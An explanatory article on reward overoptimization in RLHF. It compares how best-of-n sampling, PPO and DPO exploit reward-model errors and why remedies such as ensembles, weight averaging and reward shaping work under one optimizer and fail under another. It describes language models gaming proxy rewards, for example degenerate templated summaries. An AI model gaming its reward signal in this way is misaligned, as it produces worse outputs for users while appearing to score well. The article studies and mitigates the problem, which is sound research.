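# Why remedies for reward overoptimization work under one optimizer and fail under another

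## Reward models, three ways to optimize against them, and the problem

Developers want a language model to give answers that people judge to be good, but they cannot ask people about every answer. So they collect a limited number of human comparisons between responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. An optimizer then shifts the language model's output towards higher scores. Three common optimizers are best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning (usually with the PPO algorithm) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

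If the optimizer optimizes the score too strongly, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking, and their proposed remedies do not always work when the optimizer changes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) replaced the single reward model with five and combined the five scores cautiously, for instance by taking the lowest. This eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n sampling but only reduced it under PPO. The reward models and the scoring rule were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from how each optimizer uses a score or how strongly it optimizes.

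### Training a reward model

Training begins with comparisons. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each pair within a ranking became one comparison. The reward model is itself a language model, except that its last layer outputs one number instead of a distribution over words. To connect those numbers with people's choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for a prompt $x$ as

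$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss:

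$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every response's score leaves the loss unchanged, so a raw score is meaningless by itself, and anyone comparing several reward models should first shift their scores to a common zero.

A reward model is a rough proxy for human judgment. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labelers 69.6% of the time. These rates are not far below the 72.6% rate at which the labelers agreed with each other. A systematic bias is worse than this kind of noise because an optimizer can exploit it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a reward model with a bias towards longer summaries. Labelers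 made small edits to improve summaries, and when an edit also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

Reward models also have to score text unlike anything in their training data. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) identifies this distribution shift and inconsistent human labels as the two main difficulties in designing a reward model that resists exploitation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a single number cannot capture everything people care about, so very different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score.

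### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

The summarization researchers used human judges to test how reliable their reward model was. They trained a range of policies (a policy is the model that produces the responses) under progressively looser restraints, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. For a post by someone who wanted to take up gymnastics, an overoptimized policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend followed much the same template, including the misspellings.

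Curves like this are expensive to draw with people, since every point needs many judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the cost with a simulation that most later experiments have copied:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and declared its scores to be the truth. This is the gold reward model.
2. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred.
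3. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.
4. They optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with both models.

The proxy reward is the score the optimizer tries to increase, and the gold reward is a separate score that stands in for true quality. Overoptimization occurs when further optimization raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls.

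The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also worry that reward models may correlate with one another. Their gold and proxy models shared the GPT-3 architecture, and if both overrate the same kind of response, the simulation will show an improvement that a reader would not see. Coste and colleagues made the setup slightly more realistic by flipping a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement.

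Researchers still use the method, now with larger models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. This square root rises by a factor of only about 1.4 over their whole range, a 500-fold increase in data. A plain logarithm fits the results for their smallest proxies almost as well, but on either curve the returns to more data shrink quickly. Collecting more comparisons therefore helps only slowly, which is part of the appeal of remedies that get more from the same data.

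### Best-of-n sampling

Every optimizer starts from a reference policy, the language model before optimization. The distance the optimized model has moved from it is usually measured by KL divergence, in nats. This is the average, over responses sampled from the optimized model, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response is under that model than under the reference policy. A KL of zero means the model has not moved. Two optimizers can reach the same KL but put different amounts of pressure on the reward model.

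To see how the optimizers differ, suppose the reference policy produces four responses to a prompt, with true qualities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The reward model scores three correctly but overrates the worst by 0.5, giving scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores each finished response once, and returns the one with the highest score. It changes no weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the reward model's role here as purely that of a reranker. In the invented case, best-of-4 returns the response of quality 0.8, which a perfect reward model would also pick, so the half-point error does no harm.

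A reward model's error affects best-of-n sampling only if it changes which response ranks first. The candidates are also limited to what the reference policy already produces. The risk grows with $n$, because a larger draw is more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates. If the reference policy produces such a response once in a thousand samples, it appears in about 1.6% of draws at $n = 16$ and 63% at $n = 1{,}000$, and it is selected whenever its inflated score is the highest. But the errors don't compound from one prompt to the next, because best-of-n sampling leaves the reference policy unchanged.

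### Proximal policy optimization

PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, changes the language model itself. The developer sets it to maximize

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\beta$ controls how strongly moving away from the reference is penalized. In practice, the penalty is subtracted directly from the reward, so each response receives $r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$.

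In each round of training, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then computes each response's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the expected reward for that prompt. It raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, and the updated policy writes the next batch. The "proximal" in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) refers to a clipping rule that removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set fraction in one update. Because the rule compares the policy with its own recent version rather than with the reference policy, the policy can still move far from the reference over thousands of small updates.

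We can use the average score of the same four responses as the expected reward. With correct scores, the average is 0.5, so the worst response has an advantage of −0.3 and the response of quality 0.6 has an advantage of +0.1. With the error, the average rises to 0.625. The worst response's advantage becomes +0.075, so the update makes it more likely. The advantage of the response of quality 0.6 becomes −0.025, so the update makes it less likely. The error had no effect on best-of-4, but here it pushes two responses in the wrong direction.

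*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) builds a remedy around these flipped signs. The paper assumes that flipped signs often cause reward hacking, but the arithmetic of the update holds whether or not they do. Its experiments also reflect a change in practice. They replace PPO with a variant of GRPO, a related algorithm whose baseline is the average score of a group of responses, as in the invented case.

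Reward model errors thus affect reinforcement learning at every query, even when the overrated response is not the highest ranked. The errors also compound, because an update that rewards an overrated style makes the policy write more in that style. The next batch then lies further from the comparisons the reward model was trained on, where its scores are even less reliable. The KL penalty is meant to slow this drift.

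### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the separate reward model and the sampling loop. They began with the objective that PPO maximizes, whose exact solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it runs over all possible responses. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log[\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)] + \beta\log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term cancels. Putting the remainder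 into the Bradley–Terry loss yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The implicit reward is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. The language model therefore also serves as the reward model, and a response scores highly if training has made it more probable than it was under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

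One DPO step takes pairs from a fixed dataset and raises the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. The policy generates no responses during training. If people labeled the pairs, the half-point error in the invented case doesn't affect the labels. If a developer used the faulty reward model to label them, two of the six possible pairs are reversed (0.7 beats both 0.4 and 0.6), and they stay reversed throughout training.

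DPO has its own weakness. A policy can minimize the DPO loss while favoring responses that appear in no preference pair. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible responses. The data contain one vote for the first over the second, one vote for the reverse, and none involving the third. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, any policy that keeps them equal minimizes the loss. That includes both a policy that splits its probability between them and one that puts nearly all of it on the third.

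The 2024 experiments showed the expected overoptimization, with win rates that rose and then fell as KL grew. They used models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on a summarization task, with GPT-4 judging quality. Where the KL constraint was loose, the best results often came within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Because DPO has no separate reward model to repair, errors enter through the labels in the dataset and through whatever the loss leaves unconstrained outside it.

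### Two families of remedy

A prediction ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores by taking their mean, the lowest score (worst-case scoring), or the mean minus a multiple of their variance (variance-penalized scoring). The members of a finetune ensemble differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, while those of a pretrain ensemble also differ in the seed used for pretraining.

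A weight-averaged reward model is a single model whose parameters are the average of the parameters of several fine-tuned models. The best-known example is WARM, from Ramé and colleagues. A weight-averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, whereas a prediction ensemble takes more with each added member. Weight averaging works only if all the models started from the same pretrained network.

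Both families rely on their members making different mistakes. In an ensemble, an error that only one or a few of the reward models make (a member-specific error) shows up as disagreement, which cautious scoring can penalize. If all of them make the same error (a shared error), their scores agree, so the lowest of the five is as wrong as the highest.

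## Comparing how hard each optimizer pushes

When an ensemble shows no overoptimization under best-of-n sampling, the remedy may have worked, or best-of-n may never have selected hard enough to exploit the reward models' errors. When Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments with single reward models, they found overoptimization "difficult to observe" with the amount of sampling they could run, so they corrupted a quarter of the labels to make it easier to observe. With clean labels, there was little overoptimization for their ensembles to remove.

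The shape of the curve may not settle the matter either. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that if the gold reward is bounded and no proxy scores tie, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling either keeps moving in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. If the gold reward is still rising at the largest $n$ in an experiment, it may start to fall just beyond that $n$ or may never fall.

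### The KL of best-of-n sampling

For best-of-n sampling, researchers calculate the KL from $n$ alone. Imagine ranking every response the reference policy could give by its proxy score. Let $u$ be a response's position in the ranking, measured as the share of the reference policy's probability that lies at or below it. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws lands below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density at $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$. This density is also the factor by which best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of a response at position $u$, and the KL is the average of its logarithm:

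$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 1.8 nats for $n = 16$, 3.2 for $n = 64$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 8.4 for $n = 12{,}500$. Each extra nat requires about 2.7 times as many responses. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. At the same rate, 12 nats would take about 440,000 responses per prompt and 25,000 GPU hours.

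*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL, though many papers treat it as exact. In the paper's simplest example, the model has two equally likely outputs and the reward model prefers one of them. Best-of-n sampling can at most return that output every time, which gives a KL of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 8.4 nats at $n = 12{,}500$ and keeps growing with $n$.

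The ranking argument treats $u$ as continuous, so it is accurate only if the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the $n$ draws. This is usually true of paragraph-length answers but not of one-word answers. If the top-scoring response has a probability of 1 in 100, the KL levels off at 4.6 nats as $n$ grows. A published figure is therefore an upper bound on how far best-of-n sampling has moved.

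### A cap that PPO does not have

Best-of-n sampling returns one of $n$ draws from the reference policy, so it can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as it was under that policy. If the reference policy writes a response once in a billion samples, best-of-n with $n = 12{,}500$ will return it at most once in 80,000 runs, however high the reward model scores it.

The cap also limits the damage a bad reward model can do. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) bounds how far best-of-n sampling falls short of a better policy. One term in the bound is the reward model's error multiplied by $n$, up to a logarithmic factor. Another term shrinks as $n$ grows, because more draws cover more of what the better policy would write.

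PPO has no such cap, because its clipping rule limits only the change in each round. With the 20% limit in Coste and colleagues' experiments, a hundred rounds can multiply a small probability by about 80 million. A response that best-of-n sampling would almost never find can become PPO's usual answer through many small steps, if each step earns some reward.

### How far the main experiments went

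Three groups tested remedies under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) and Coste and colleagues tested ensembles, while Ramé and colleagues tested weight averaging. In all three studies, reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did.

| Study | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
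|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | $n$ up to 12,500 (8.4 nats) | PPO, plotted to 150 nats |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | $n$ up to 32 for dialogue (2.5 nats) and 64 for summaries (3.2 nats) | PPO at 5 to 7 penalty strengths per task, with KL "much higher" than under best-of-n |
| Ramé and colleagues | $n$ up to 8 for a PaLM policy (1.2 nats) and 1,000 for a T5 policy (5.9 nats) | A variant of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, plotted to about 1,000 nats with clean labels and 175 with corrupted ones |

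Ramé and colleagues changed the language model along with the optimizer. Their longest best-of-n runs used T5, while all their reinforcement learning used PaLM.

Taken at face value, the gap in the first row is enormous. To reach 150 nats, best-of-n sampling would need $\log n \approx 151$, or about $4 \times 10^{65}$ responses per prompt, which nobody could generate. PPO gets there with a fairly modest change to each of many tokens, because the log ratio between two policies is a sum over tokens, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) sets out. Over a response of 256 tokens, the longest that Coste and colleagues allowed, 150 nats comes to about 0.6 nats per token, which makes each token on average about 1.8 times as probable as it was under the reference policy.

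The far ends of these plots may not matter much in practice. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* warns that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. Developers would probably discard some of the policies at several hundred nats, but those policies still help show where a remedy stops working.

### Why 150 nats may not mean 150 nats

Coste and colleagues calculated KL differently for PPO than for best-of-n. Researchers have to estimate PPO's KL from sampled responses. A plain average of the log ratio is unbiased, but it is noisy and can come out negative, even though true KL is never negative. Coste and colleagues instead used half the average of the squared log ratio, a formula from Schulman's *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020).

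The squared version is less noisy but biased. In Schulman's test on two normal distributions, its error was only 0.2% when the true KL was 0.005, but it was 25% too high when the true KL was 0.5. The squared estimate averages $\mathrm{KL} + \mathrm{KL}^2/2$ in this example, so the error grows with the true KL. An estimate of 150 nats would correspond to a true KL of about 16.3. Best-of-n sampling could match that with roughly 34 million responses per prompt, which is still impractical but far fewer than $10^{65}$.

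A similar limit applies to language models, even though they are not normal distributions. The true KL is the average log ratio, and an average can't exceed the square root of the average square. So if the squared log ratio of whole responses averages 300, the true KL is at most $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17.3 nats.

The comparison depends on whether Coste and colleagues squared the log ratio of each whole response or of each token. The formula in their appendix fits either reading. *KDRL* (2025) squares the log ratio of each token. If Coste and colleagues did this and added up the results, the true KL of a 256-token response could be as high as 277 nats. Depending on the reading, PPO may have gone about twice as far as best-of-n sampling in their experiments, or thirty times as far. They warn that the two KL scales differ.

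Schulman also proposed an estimator that adds a correction term with an average of zero, and in the normal example it was unbiased and less noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) tested it on a language model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. There it was noticeably biased and very noisy, because a few negative reviews were likely under the original model but the fine-tuned one hardly ever wrote them. The other estimators in the comparison, including the plain average, all gave 6.76 nats.

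*KDRL* shows that the squared version of the estimator has the correct gradient on average even though its value is biased. It can therefore work well as a penalty in the training loss but mislead readers when it is used as the axis of a plot.

### Gao and colleagues' comparison

Even a perfect estimate of KL would not make two optimizers comparable. The main evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who ran best-of-n sampling and PPO against the same kinds of proxy reward model. They kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters for most experiments, varied the size of the proxy, and turned PPO's KL penalty off. They then looked for simple curves that described how the gold reward changes with distance from the reference policy. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the best fits were

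$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{BoN}} - \beta_{\mathrm{BoN}}\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold reward. In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how fast the reward rises at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization pulls it back. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and for reinforcement learning a single $\alpha$ fitted all sizes, so a larger reward model helped only by lowering $\beta$.

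The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has a known flaw: its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, the start of training.

Under best-of-n sampling, the gold reward curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL to reach its peak, and it both improved and worsened the responses more slowly per nat of KL.

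Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method moves away from the reference policy. Best-of-n sampling searches close to that policy, and its KL grows only with $\log n$. PPO's steps build on one another, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of this movement may not increase the reward. Suppose a response has ten places where the reference policy is equally likely to write "do not" or "don't", and PPO drifts until it always writes "don't". This adds 6.9 nats of KL, more than best-of-1,000 does, but a reader would hardly notice the change. Conversely, a small change to exactly the right behavior can alter the reward a great deal while adding very little KL.

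Best-of-n sampling uses little more KL than its gain in proxy reward requires. Khalaf and colleagues studied a close variant that draws a random number of responses each time. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, the variant's KL is within 0.007 nats of the minimum needed for the proxy reward it gains. This is consistent with the observation in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) that best-of-n sampling often achieves a better trade-off between win rate and KL than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

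For these reasons, Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. They instead plotted gold reward directly against proxy reward, and the two optimizers looked much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needed a bigger rise in proxy reward to achieve the same improvement in gold reward. It then peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n sampling did, which a reader would not expect from how quickly each method used up KL.

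These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much messier. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. By $n = 30{,}000$, the selected answer was a definition of a pothole, and the gold reward had recovered to 0.55.

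### Choosing a common scale

KL remains useful for comparing runs of the same optimizer. Gao and colleagues found clean trends within each method, and the peak came at nearly the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. KL is less useful for comparing different optimizers because it doesn't show whether the policy moved in a direction that affects the reward. It also adds up over tokens, so a policy can reach a larger KL just by learning to write longer answers.

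The gain in proxy reward is a better measure of optimization pressure because both optimizers are designed to increase it. But it doesn't show whether the gain came from familiar responses or from text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. PPO can also reach proxy rewards that best-of-$n$ can't match at any practical $n$, so the two can't be compared at those rewards.

Ensembles also make it harder to compare runs by proxy reward. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest of five scores, while mean scoring uses their average, so the same response can get a lower proxy reward under worst-case scoring. Gao and colleagues shifted all scores to a common zero, but this does not make a one-point gain under worst-case scoring equal to a one-point gain under a single reward model. Scoring all the runs with one additional reward model would put them on a common scale, but that exact score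 would not have been the optimization target in any run.

Compute matters most to whoever pays for the system, but it is the least informative measure of optimization pressure. Best-of-n sampling uses extra compute on every prompt, while PPO uses most of its extra compute during training. Even two PPO runs with the same number of steps can apply different amounts of pressure. Coste and colleagues trained most policies for 3,000 steps, but trained those using their largest reward models (1.3 billion parameters) for 6,000 because these policies changed more slowly. The advantage of ensembles over single reward models was clearer in the longer runs, so stopping every run at 3,000 steps would have led them to underestimate the benefit of ensembles.

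### One run over time, or many finished runs

Researchers can plot reward against KL for reinforcement learning in two ways. Coste and colleagues recorded both quantities throughout single training runs. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy at each of several KL penalty strengths and plotted only the final policies. They trained each policy for 20,000 steps, by which time it had roughly converged.

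Eisenstein and colleagues object to the single-run method because a policy halfway through training may not have the highest reward achievable at its KL. Longer training under a suitable penalty might find a better policy at the same KL. A comparison of two remedies at 20 nats could then reflect how quickly each run learned rather than how well each reward model withstood optimization.

They applied the finished-run method to a summarization task, training policies against single reward models of 220 million parameters and scoring the results with a much larger reward model. Weakening the penalty from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the average score from −0.97 to −0.40, but weakening it further to 0.01 lowered the score to −1.78. Since all the runs had roughly converged, unfinished training probably doesn't explain the drop.

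However, the method requires a lot of training. Testing seven penalty strengths, as in their dialogue experiments, takes 140,000 training steps for each reward model or ensemble. The method also measures only the final policy. If a policy was excellent at step 5,000 and poor at step 20,000, only the poor result is recorded, although a developer who checked the responses regularly could have stopped at the good one. Ramé and colleagues combined the two approaches on a small scale by following each run over time and repeating the experiment at three penalty strengths, both for a single reward model and for an average of six.

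## Checking whether a remedy can act on the optimizer at all

Some remedies fail under an optimizer because they change something it never uses. Such failures are unrelated to the reward model's errors. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order in which the scores rank a prompt's candidates. PPO also uses the gaps between scores, and it updates the policy's weights, which best-of-n sampling does not change. From these differences, a researcher can often predict that a remedy will work under PPO and do nothing under best-of-n, and would then learn nothing about the reward model by running the experiment.

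### Transformations that keep the order

Suppose a developer replaces every score $r$ with $f(r)$, where $f$ is strictly increasing, so that a higher score always gives a higher result. For any two candidates,

$$r(x,y_i) > r(x,y_j) \iff f\big(r(x,y_i)\big) > f\big(r(x,y_j)\big)$$

so the candidate with the highest $r$ also has the highest $f(r)$. This holds for every prompt and every $n$, whatever mistakes the reward model makes. Given the same draws, best-of-n sampling returns exactly the same responses, and the gold reward doesn't move.

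PPO's updates do change. The advantage of a response becomes $f(r)$ minus the expected $f(r)$, and the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(f(r)/\beta)$. Both depend on the gaps between scores. The table shows the effect of using raw scores or their sigmoids, with $\beta = 1$, on three responses that the reference policy writes equally often: a poor one, a good one, and a bad one that the reward model badly overrates.

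| Response | Raw score | Sigmoid | Advantage, raw | Advantage, sigmoid | Final probability, raw | Final probability, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | −1 | 0.27 | −2.67 | −0.40 | 0.2% | 21.5% |
| Good | 1 | 0.73 | −0.67 | +0.07 | 1.8% | 34.1% |
| Overrated | 5 | 0.99 | +3.33 | +0.33 | 98.0% | 44.4% |

Best-of-n sampling picks the overrated response from these three with or without the sigmoid. PPO with raw scores makes the good response less likely at the first update, while PPO with the sigmoid makes it more likely. Although the sigmoid shrinks all the scores, a stronger KL penalty can't replace it, because the penalty doesn't change the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. With raw scores, the gap between the top two responses is twice the gap between the bottom two at any $\beta$, but the sigmoid reduces that ratio to 0.57.

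Straight-line transformations, $f(r) = ar + b$ with $a$ positive, are a special case. The constant $b$ cancels out of the advantage, and multiplying the scores by $a$ has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by $a$. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) proves that two reward functions related in this way become identical when standardized to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxy scores only after their experiments. They note that rescaling has no effect on best-of-n sampling and probably none on reinforcement learning, because Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights, is insensitive to the scale of the loss. Their argument about reinforcement learning applies to runs without a KL penalty, as most of theirs were, but with a fixed penalty, rescaling changes how much the scores count relative to the penalty.

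### When a transformation does change the choice

The proof requires $f$ to be strictly increasing, and clipping is not a strictly increasing function. A ceiling of 5 gives the same value to candidates with scores of 6, 8 and 12. If best-of-n sampling breaks the tie by taking the first one, the choice is effectively random, because the candidates are independent draws. A ceiling can therefore reduce overoptimization under best-of-n. If 1% of the reference policy's responses reach the ceiling, best-of-n at large $n$ returns a random member of that 1%.

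Rounding can create ties by accident. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the sigmoid of any number above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1. A researcher who finds that a sigmoid changes best-of-n results should check the number format first.

A transformation can also change the ranking if a developer applies it to several scores before combining them. Suppose two reward models give one response scores of 6 and 0, and another response 2 and 2. The first response has the higher mean, 3 against 2. After a sigmoid, the means are 0.75 and 0.88, so the second response ranks higher. Worst-case scoring keeps the same ranking if every reward model's scores get the same transformation, since the lowest score stays the lowest.

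Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested a log-sigmoid transformation with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. In their example, one response has a 90% chance of beating a reference response on each quality, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. The two responses have equal summed raw scores, but the balanced one scores higher if the developer takes the log-sigmoid of each score's lead over the reference before summing. They ran both best-of-n sampling, with $n$ up to 191, and PPO, and counted how often the output beat the original model's median response on both qualities. The transformed sum did better than the raw sum under both optimizers. They credit the best-of-n gain mainly to better balance between the two qualities, because best-of-n stayed too close to the original model for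 much reward hacking.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) also transforms each reward before adding them. It discounts helpfulness above a threshold and penalizes harmfulness more heavily below a threshold. The method changes only the rewards used in training, but using the same sum in best-of-n could change which response is chosen.

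### What reward shaping does in training

Reward shaping means transforming scores before reinforcement learning uses them. To show why this can help, Wang and colleagues compare two responses that have a 99% and a 99.9% chance of beating a good reference response. People would hardly notice the difference, and a reward model probably can't detect it reliably. Yet with $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10. Training on the log-sigmoid of each response's score minus the reference's score multiplies it by only 1.01. In their PPO experiments with a single reward model, the transformed score gave better win rates at every KL they tested. It also reduced two habits that raw scores encouraged, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

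Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts, using a reward model that picked the preferred response about 70% of the time. After one pass through the data, the language model DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rates below are adjusted for response length, and 50% would mean no improvement.

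| Score used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardized with the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the lead over a strong reference score | 47.6% |
| Rescaled with the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over reference responses (their method, PAR) | 70.8% |

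Fu and colleagues conclude that a shaped reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their table shows that a limit is not enough, since the clipped score had one and still failed completely. The clipping limits follow the running mean, so they can rise as the scores inflate.

The 67% result is harder to explain by the shape of the curve. Rescaling with a minimum and maximum is linear at any given moment, so it can't discount high scores relative to middling ones. It squeezes all scores into a narrow range, which increases the relative weight of the fixed KL penalty. That penalty was weak (a coefficient of 0.005), and in a separate test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Some of the benefit in the table may therefore come from correcting a penalty that was too small. A fairer test would tune the penalty separately for each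 method, as Wang and colleagues did by training at many penalty strengths.

The effect also varied among reinforcement learning algorithms. In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared PAR with raw scores on four base models, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero with raw scores but stayed stable with PAR. Under GRPO, the difference was smaller. Llama 3.1 8B ended at about 62% with PAR and 52% with raw scores, but Qwen3-4B did slightly better with raw scores, 84% against 81%. PPO trains a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward, and very large scores make that harder to learn. GRPO has no critic, so shaping helps it less, and DPO has no explicit score to shape.

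PAR's main benefit was to keep the policy good for longer, which gives a developer more time to stop training. It did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint.

Reward shaping can also prepare a policy for later selection. *InfAlign* (2024) chooses the reward transformation used in training to suit the procedure that will run on the finished model, such as best-of-n sampling. The same transformation would have no effect if applied only at the selection step, but in training it changes the policy that generates the candidates.

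### Offsets that differ from prompt to prompt

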